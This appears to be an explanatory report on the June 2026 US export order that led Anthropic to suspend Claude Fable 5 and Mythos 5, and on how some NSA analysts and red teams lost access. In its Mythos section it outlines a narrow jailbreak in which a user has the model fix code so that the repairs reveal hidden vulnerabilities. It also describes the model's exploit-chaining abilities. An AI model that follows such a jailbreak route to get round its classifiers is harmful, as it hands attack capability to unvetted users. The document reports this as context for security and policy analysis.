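# How White House limits cost parts of the NSA access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026

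## What happened in June 2026, and what are Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to keep all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA) also lost Mythos 5, the news site Defense One reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the export controls (legal limits on giving technology to foreign countries or foreign persons) on June 30. Fable 5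 returned to public use on July 1. Anthropic did not name the organisations that regained Mythos 5 first, and at the end of June it was still working with officials to restore the model to its other partners.

The NSA collects foreign intelligence, mostly by intercepting communications and other electronic signals, and helps protect the government's classified computer systems. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads US Cyber Command, the part of the military that defends and attacks computer networks. He is therefore responsible for both breaking into foreign systems and defending American ones, and a tool that finds weaknesses in software is useful for either job.

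### Three models, two of them called Mythos

News reports often say just "Mythos", which can mean either of two models. The earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026. Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model and attributed its ability to break software to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

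A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a "zero-day" is one that the software's developers don't yet know about. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several vulnerabilities into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic reported these flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had fixed all of them by the time of the announcement. Such a model is sensitive because it can turn flaws into exploits, and a working exploit is most of what an intruder needs, whereas a list of flaws mainly helps the people who have to fix them.

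Anthropic therefore did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. On June 9 it released a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but its safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that scan a conversation for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, knowing that they would also catch harmless requests, and said they stepped in during under 5% of sessions.

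Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered it to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and described the gain in sober terms: comparable to the older model or somewhat stronger in most cases, and much cheaper. (AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of a word.)

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 |
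| Who could use it | Organisations that Anthropic selected | The same organisations, as an upgrade | The general public |
| Main protection against cyber misuse | Restricted access | Restricted access | Classifiers that hand risky requests to Opus 4.8 |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

Mythos 5 had been out for three days when Anthropic switched it off, so most of what government users knew about "Mythos" by mid-June probably came from Mythos Preview. The order did not name that older model, and one of Defense One's two sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements.

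Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using the skills that Anthropic reserved for a small, selected group. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. Suppose a classifier blocks a user who asks for the security holes in a program. The user might instead ask the model to read the program and fix whatever is wrong with it, then learn of the holes from the repairs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique behind the June 12 order as essentially of this kind. Such a jailbreak is narrow because it opens up only one sort of behaviour, whereas a universal jailbreak would let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards.

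Developers usually look for jailbreaks before a launch by hiring or inviting a red team, a group of authorised testers who attack a system so that its owner can fix weaknesses before an enemy finds them. Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, although the British institute made some progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Red teams can also attack computer networks, and the NSA has teams that test the government's networks in this way.

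### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the programme through which Anthropic decided who could use the Mythos models. Anthropic expected other developers to have equally capable models soon (in June it estimated six to twelve months) and feared that some would release them without safeguards. It wanted to give the people who maintain the world's most widely used software time to find and fix vulnerabilities first. Partners were to use the model for defence, for example by scanning their own code or staging attacks on their own systems, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

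Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, counts roughly 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) also gives a total of about 200. The April announcement had listed twelve launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and mentioned over 40 further organisations without naming them. Other reports gave lower totals. Axios's *Scoop*, on the NSA's use of Mythos Preview, put the total at around 40, and Defense One later wrote that the programme had expanded to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Some of the 200 may not have had a Mythos model when the order came ten days after Anthropic's June 2 announcement, because each new partner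 first had to meet the company's security requirements.

The partners that joined in June came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By then, the first 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a broader programme for security professionals.

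The public list of partners included no government agencies, but a source told Axios that the NSA was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. The NSA's reported involvement was awkward for the Defense Department, which was telling a court at the time that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The dispute began over contract terms. Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won its first direct contract with the Defense Department in 2025, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). The department then wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, on terms that would permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed, with two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.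 At a meeting in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that if it kept these exceptions, the department could invoke the Defense Production Act and treat Anthropic as essential to national security, or declare it a supply-chain risk. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first assumed that the military needed Claude and the second that using it was unsafe.

Anthropic held to its exceptions. On February 27, President Trump instructed every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology immediately. In his own post, Hegseth directed his department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also allowed up to six months of continued service so the department could switch suppliers. Anthropic received the formal letters on March 4. They made two designations,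 one under a statute specific to the Defense Department (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713). Anthropic had to challenge them in two different courts, which led to the conflicting rulings.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, opens with the two sides' positions. Anthropic holds that Claude cannot yet be used safely in fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that a government that wants the technology must agree not to use it for those purposes. The department holds that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do.

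The department's position reflected a worry about depending on Anthropic. Axios reported that some defence officials thought the company's stance showed it could not be trusted to be available when the military needed it, which Anthropic denied. Government lawyers later argued that an AI model is too large and opaque for the department to examine as it would hardware, so a supplier with objections could build them into the product undetected. The department also denied wanting either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was over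 who had the right to set them.

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its public views, denied it fair process and gone beyond what the statutes allow. Lin largely agreed, and on March 26 she blocked the section 3252 designation and both of the February 27 directives. She said that a department worried about its chain of command could just stop using Claude, and that the measures instead "appear designed to punish Anthropic", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She read the statute as covering sabotage by an adversary, not a domestic supplier that criticises its customer. On April 3 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, restored Anthropic's products to the standing they had before Trump's post.

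Five days later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and had raised substantial challenges, but decided that the government's interest in national security outweighed that harm for the time being. They left the merits for later, so the two courts had reached opposite outcomes without yet disagreeing on the law. At a hearing on May 19, two of the three judges sounded doubtful that they could second-guess Hegseth, as Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On June 3 the department formally rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider, according to MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026).

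In early June, the courts had left civilian agencies free to use Claude, but one designation remained in force at the Pentagon. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet both of Axios's sources said it was using Mythos Preview, and one said use was spreading within the department. This is evidence against the claim that Anthropic's software was too dangerous for the department to use, but it isn't proof, because a department may well keep using a product it distrusts if it has nothing as good.

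Both courts have since ruled in full, and they now disagree. On August 27 Lin held the section 3252 designation unlawful. She took the Pentagon's continued efforts to work with Anthropic as evidence that it did not truly fear sabotage, as Weinger reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law is meant to address, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to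 rehear the case, which was still open in November, as Krumins and Ligon record in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The June 12 order came nine days after the Pentagon refused to reconsider the supply-chain risk designation, but the two actions were legally separate. The Defense Department made the designation under purchasing law because of a dispute over contract terms. It governs what the military and its suppliers may buy and use for defence work. The Commerce Department issued the June 12 order under export control law after a report of a jailbreak. That order governed which people could use two particular models, whoever the customer was. The designation stayed in place when the government lifted the export controls on June 30.

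## What did the June 12 order forbid, and why were the models switched off for everyone?

The June 12 order was a private letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, on a Friday, and said that evening that it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) drew on a copy its reporters saw on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day.

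Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could in principle have applied for licences for its foreign customers, but under one of the rules Lutnick cited, officials presume they will refuse such applications, so applying would not have restored those customers' access quickly.

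### The calls before the letter

Earlier that day, at 1 p.m., the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute the deadline to the Commerce Department, while a person close to Anthropic attributed it to the White House in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). In the same Politico article, a senior White House official said the administration acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us", but the person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked.

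The evidence for the deadline therefore comes mainly from unnamed people on Anthropic's side, who may be the same person, and none of the officials quoted in these articles confirmed it. Still, the two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem. A 90-minute deadline starting at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Politico's sources described three calls that day between Amodei and senior officials, who urged him to withdraw the model while he asked for more time and information. If there was a deadline, it probably passed while the two sides were still talking. They still disagree about whether Anthropic had a real choice and when the talks began. An official told Axios that the talks went on for hours early on Friday, whereas the person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei at about noon. Anthropic had taken both models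 offline by about 10 p.m.

### How a letter can impose an export control

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Sending any of these out of the country is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a company that shows controlled chip designs to a French visitor in New York has exported them to France.

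Only some exports need a licence. BIS usually publishes rules setting out which items need one and for which destinations. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain transactions now require a licence. The requirement applies at once, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and has sometimes followed them with public restrictions.

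Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 law, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. BIS names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and a further group that includes Iran and North Korea.

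The legal basis is therefore public, but the evidence behind it is not. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he pointed to the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both can be right, because a letter can state the risk that the regulation requires without giving supporting facts. That evening, Anthropic complained that it had received no specific details of the concern.

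The regulation also fits the order poorly because it deals with the military intelligence services of particular countries, while the order covered the whole world, including allies such as France and South Korea. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds, but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. The order may have been so broad because a ban limited to Russia and China would be easy to evade, since an intelligence officer can open an account from a third country.

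### Why Americans lost the models too

Suppose three customers use Fable 5 through the same website: a US citizen in Virginia, a French engineer in New York on a temporary work visa, and a firm in Seoul. Under the government's interpretation, serving the Seoul firm is an ordinary export, and serving the engineer is a deemed export to France. Anthropic needed a licence for both and had none. It could lawfully have kept serving the US citizen if it could distinguish that customer from the engineer.

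Anthropic could not do that in an evening. An online service typically has a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location. Location might be enough to block the Seoul firm, but the other two both connect from the United States and may well both pay with American bank cards. Many people also use a model through another company's software, which forwards their requests to Anthropic. Anthropic may then know which company is its customer but not who typed the question. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the controls could extend to such indirect use by foreign staff. Because the order took effect immediately and any mistake carried penalties, the safe course was to block all three. Anthropic gave essentially this explanation itself.

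This explanation is more convincing for Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, than for Mythos 5, which only a small number of trusted organisations had. Given a few days, Anthropic might have asked each of those organisations to certify that only Americans were using the model. But it had only hours, and the organisations presumably employed foreign nationals. The order also covered any foreign employees of Anthropic who helped to run the model. When the government loosened the order on June 26, it exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and of certain partners, Mayer Brown reported, which suggests that employees' nationality had been an obstacle.

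If the engineer in New York had held a green card, the order would not have applied. The letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as the refugees and people granted asylum that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* give as examples. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, therefore described the exempt group too narrowly in writing that the administration had told Anthropic to limit access to US citizens. In another respect, the letter was broader than most accounts of it. It covered "any destination worldwide", so it seems to have required a licence even for an American using the model on a business trip to Seoul. These distinctions had no practical effect while both models were off for everyone.

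### Is using a model over the internet an export?

The example assumes that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, which many export lawyers doubt. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers. BIS wrote in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown noted that those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access, and this suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

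One possible answer is that Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology little by little through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version, object code, from which a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's replies one.

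Commerce could also argue that a model's answers are technology. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that an answer might contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This argument avoids the question of whether access is a release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter placed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they might help someone build.

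Rozenshtein, writing before the text was public, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. Lawyers were more critical once they could read the letter. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API is the channel through which one program sends requests to another.) On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

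Under the published rules, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users. Their case is weaker for Anthropic employees who could handle the weights, because the weights come much closer to what the regulations mean by "technology". Whatever its chances in court, Anthropic could have ignored the order that night only by continuing to serve foreign users under threat of prosecution. It complied and said publicly that it disagreed.

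### What stayed available

All of Anthropic's other models stayed on, including Opus 4.8. Bloomberg reported that some organisations also kept Claude Mythos Preview, and the networking equipment maker Cisco and the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos confirmed this. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that Anthropic had limited the preview to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. The reporting does not establish that all 200 kept access, and it was unclear how Anthropic decided which ones would.

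The letter's wording may explain why some users kept Mythos Preview. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the licence requirement applied to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and so not to the preview. If so, Anthropic was free to leave the preview on for everyone who had it, including foreigners. But it was more cautious with at least one foreign body. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Project Glasswing and then heard that it would not get access. The Next Web concluded that who kept the preview followed the export rule, but two American companies and one European agency are weak evidence of a pattern.

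Customers that kept the preview lost less than the headlines suggested, since Anthropic described Mythos 5 as a modest advance at best in most cases. Customers that had already moved their work to Mythos 5 would still have had to move it back.

### Why headlines blamed the White House

The White House seems to have made the decision, and Commerce had the legal power to carry it out. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that Commerce sent the letter. Axios wrongly wrote that the White House had sent it, and Defense One attributed the limits to the White House. On the Friday morning, Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, discussed the model with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, who heads the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.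 Bessent and Cairncross then pressed Amodei on the calls, and Lutnick joined them, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*. PBS reported that the president had agreed before his team imposed the restrictions.

Commerce did not need other departments' formal agreement because the order was an "is informed" letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS can send such a letter without their sign-off. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. The Defense Department therefore had no formal vote on an order that would cut off parts of the NSA from the model. The NSA may still have been involved in the discussion. A White House official told Politico that officials had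 consulted the agency about the jailbreak findings before they acted.

### The objection to the procedure

Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) on national security grounds. The government does not publish such letters, so another company could have received one earlier without the public knowing. Earlier controls mostly covered the chips used to train and run AI. The Biden administration wrote a rule covering model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

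Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. It wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order did not meet that standard. According to Anthropic, the government had supplied only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and applying the same test to every developer would halt new releases across the industry. In an essay that same month, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions.

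"Is informed" letters exist because an adversary can exploit the delay that a public rule brings. If the officials were right about the danger, a long consultation would have left the model available throughout. These risks could justify acting quickly at first, but they do not explain why Anthropic received no written evidence with the letter.

On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817, the section of the 2018 law that Lutnick had cited. Kessler addressed only part of this when he testified in July. He said that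 "is informed" letters need not go through the process used for licences, but that does not settle whether a control under § 4817 must go through the process in that section.

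## Which parts of the NSA lost access, and how did an order about foreigners reach them?

Unnamed sources described the NSA staff who lost Claude Mythos 5 only as some of the agency's analysts and as its red teams. No published account names an office or directorate, or gives the number of people affected. Both groups lost the model because Anthropic switched it off for every customer. The June 12 order did not itself bar them from using it, because the NSA hires only US citizens. It is less certain when their access ended, which version of Mythos they lost, and whether others at the agency kept a version.

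### Who reported the loss

Defense One published the most detailed account on the evening of Tuesday, June 23. David DiMolfetta wrote it for Nextgov/FCW, a sister site that covers federal technology, and drew on two people familiar with the matter. One said some analysts had learned the previous Friday that they would lose Mythos. The other thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. Each claim comes from one unnamed person, and DiMolfetta did not say where either worked, who had notified the analysts or what the arrangements were.

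The red teams came into the story through Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, who quoted Senator Mark Warner in the magazine's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models*. Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours. Social media users took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi replied on X that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally and that he should have added caveats, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* dates his clarification to June 21.

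Joshi later posted a correction from a US official, who said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a red-team test of internal networks. The official added that the agency's red teams no longer had Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. DiMolfetta reported the post, so his account of the explanation is third-hand. The loss is still fairly credible, because the official was trying to calm people down about the test and had no obvious reason to invent something that made the administration's own order look harmful.

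The New York Times published its own report after Joshi's post, according to DiMolfetta. Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, a wire story by the Russian state broadcaster RT, quotes the Times as saying that the loss "deprived" the agency of a tool that "impressed and alarmed its analysts" with its skill at finding software weaknesses. RT is an unreliable source on American intelligence, but here it was relaying the Times's words, and it gave the same cause as DiMolfetta, the export restrictions. PULSE's *N.S.A. Lost Access to Powerful A.I. Model Amid Anthropic Dispute*, a page that takes its title from the Times headline, includes an automated summary that instead attributes the loss to Mythos having found flaws in classified systems. The software wrote that summary from five headlines, and none of the reporters gave that explanation.

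An Associated Press story from June 23, carried by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, partly supports Joshi's official. In it, an unnamed US official said the testing had gone through Project Glasswing. That agrees with Joshi's account of how the red teams got the model, although the same official may have spoken to both journalists. The story does not mention anyone at the NSA losing access.

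The NSA, by email, and Anthropic both declined to comment to the Associated Press. The question was about the testing, so the NSA's refusal neither confirms nor denies the cut-off. The NSA's membership of Glasswing, the version its testers used and the staff involved also remain unconfirmed on the record. The agency had a reason to keep quiet besides protecting its methods. The Economist reported that Hegseth boasted on June 13 of having "kicked Anthropic out" of the Pentagon three months earlier. Admitting the loss of Mythos would have meant admitting that part of Hegseth's own department had been using it.

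### Analysts, red teams or both

The two descriptions may refer to the same people. At an intelligence agency, "analyst" can mean someone who studies intercepted messages or someone who takes software apart to see how it fails. The analysts in the Times report admired the model's ability to find software weaknesses, so they were probably the second kind. A reporter could reasonably call a member of a red team an analyst.

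A later Times article suggests the same. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer in August, cites officials who said that the Pentagon was not allowing Claude for intelligence analysis or for writing code. The NSA could still use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, and was using them to test the military's network defences and look for weaknesses in the networks of countries such as China and Russia. If the same rule applied in June, the analysts who lost Mythos 5 were doing one of those two jobs. Red teams do the first, but it is unknown whether anyone doing the second lost the model.

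DiMolfetta's phrase "parts of" the NSA does not show that the rest of the agency kept Mythos 5. The model was so new that perhaps only a few teams had started using it.

### From a rule about foreigners to an American agency

The general shutdown reached the NSA because the agency was one of Anthropic's customers. According to the legal and security site Lawfare, Mythos 5 was available only to participants in Project Glasswing, and several outlets reported that the NSA was one of them. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists the agency among roughly 50 organisations with access at the time. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* includes it in the first 40. On this account, the NSA lost the model as any other Glasswing member did, and no separate decision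 to cut it off was needed.

Anthropic's reason for shutting out everyone was that it could not check users' nationality. That reason is weakest for the NSA, which employs only U.S. citizens and could have certified its users that same evening.

The possible reasons why this did not happen are all inferences. Anthropic had only hours to comply, and some of its foreign employees may have helped run the service the NSA used. Any liaison officer from an allied agency would also have counted as a foreign person. Anthropic may also have had no quick way to turn Mythos 5 off for commercial customers while leaving it on for the NSA.

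The government could have prevented the loss more easily than Anthropic. Commerce could have written an exception for federal agencies, or assured the company that it could keep serving them. Officials almost certainly knew that the NSA used Mythos. In May, the Times reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the agency, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. Wiles also took part in the White House discussions on the morning of June 12. If the company's account of that day is right, officials first asked Anthropic to take both models down altogether, which would also have cut off the NSA. The published accounts don't show whether officials accepted that outcome or assumed that the agency's access was separate and would survive.

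The quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a less likely cause than the June export control, though the Times put the quarrel in its headline. The supply-chain risk designation dated from March, and the NSA had used Mythos Preview for weeks despite it.

### Why the analysts heard on a Friday

The analysts apparently heard on June 19, a week after Anthropic had switched Mythos 5 off. DiMolfetta wrote only "Friday" in his article of Tuesday, June 23, but news writers normally use a weekday without a date to mean the most recent one. He used "Monday" in the same way for a warning about AI and cyberattacks from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

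The June 19 date depends on one word from one source, and there are two reasons to doubt it. June 19 is Juneteenth, a federal holiday and an odd day to send staff a notice. June 12, the day of the order, was also a Friday, so a source who said "that Friday" might have meant June 12. If analysts heard that evening that they would lose the model, there would be no delay to explain. June 19 is still the better reading of what DiMolfetta wrote.

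The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26. Anyone who lost access on June 12 went without it for at least two weeks, while anyone who lost it on June 19 may have gone without it for only one.

If the notice did go out on June 19, the most ordinary explanation is that analysts had already lost access by then. Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding on June 12 and said it was working to restore access as soon as possible. NSA managers may have waited a few days for access to return before formally telling staff. This fits the order of events but not the source's wording, since analysts who "would lose" access presumably still had some.

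Another possibility is that the NSA had its own copy, which kept running. According to the Times report that The Decoder summarised, intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Mythos could run on older chips. That supposedly made it the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. Those networks are cut off from the internet, so a model has to run on machines inside them, and Anthropic could not necessarily turn it off remotely. Someone would have had to shut it off separately, which might well take a week.

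This explanation is hard to square with how new Mythos 5 was. In August, a Pentagon official said the department had shown its agility by integrating a version of Google's Gemini within four days of release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. To have Mythos 5 running on a classified network by June 12, the NSA would have had to integrate it within three days of release or receive it before then. A copy inside the agency's networks in mid-June was more likely to be Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

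A third explanation is that Anthropic, or the government, spent the week reviewing Glasswing's members one by one. The Next Web reported on June 19 that ENISA, the EU agency that lost its promised place in the programme, was also told on a Friday, and it described Anthropic as in effect deciding case by case. If the NSA's access was reviewed in the same round, the two notices would be likely to go out on the same day. But the shared timing is weak evidence, because ENISA was a foreign body still waiting for access, while the NSA was an American agency that had been using Mythos since April.

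### Mythos 5, Mythos Preview or both

Membership in Glasswing can explain the loss of Mythos 5, which members could get only through the programme. But Cisco and Dragos were also members and kept Mythos Preview, so membership alone can't explain why the red teams would lose everything called Mythos.

Joshi's official may have meant only that the red teams lost Mythos 5. "Mythos" could mean either model, but DiMolfetta named Mythos 5 in his first sentence, and his second source's remark about earlier versions fits this reading well. In that case, the red teams would have lost a model they had barely begun to use and could have gone back to the one they knew.

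That is hard to reconcile with the official reportedly saying, without mentioning a version, that the red teams no longer had access to Mythos. Warner described their test on June 11, two days after the release of Mythos 5, so they had probably done most or all of it with the preview. If they still had the preview in late June, it would be strange to say they had lost access.

So the red teams may have lost the preview as well. IBTimes UK describes the Glasswing members that kept it as "select domestic enterprise partners", which would leave out government agencies, but it gives no source for the phrase. A second article on the same site, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, however, says that allied governments kept the preview, also without a source. If so, it would be very odd for Anthropic to take the same model away from an American agency.

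The government may have made that decision itself. Officials usually use "authority", the word in DiMolfetta's description of the post, to mean legal permission, and would be less likely to use it for a customer's account with a supplier. The supply-chain risk designation was still in force, so the red teams presumably needed special permission to use any Anthropic product. If that permission covered only work under Glasswing, a cautious lawyer might have suspended it once the administration had declared the programme's newest model a security risk. A legal review would also explain the week's delay. However, no source reports such a review, and this explanation depends on a single word that may be DiMolfetta's own.

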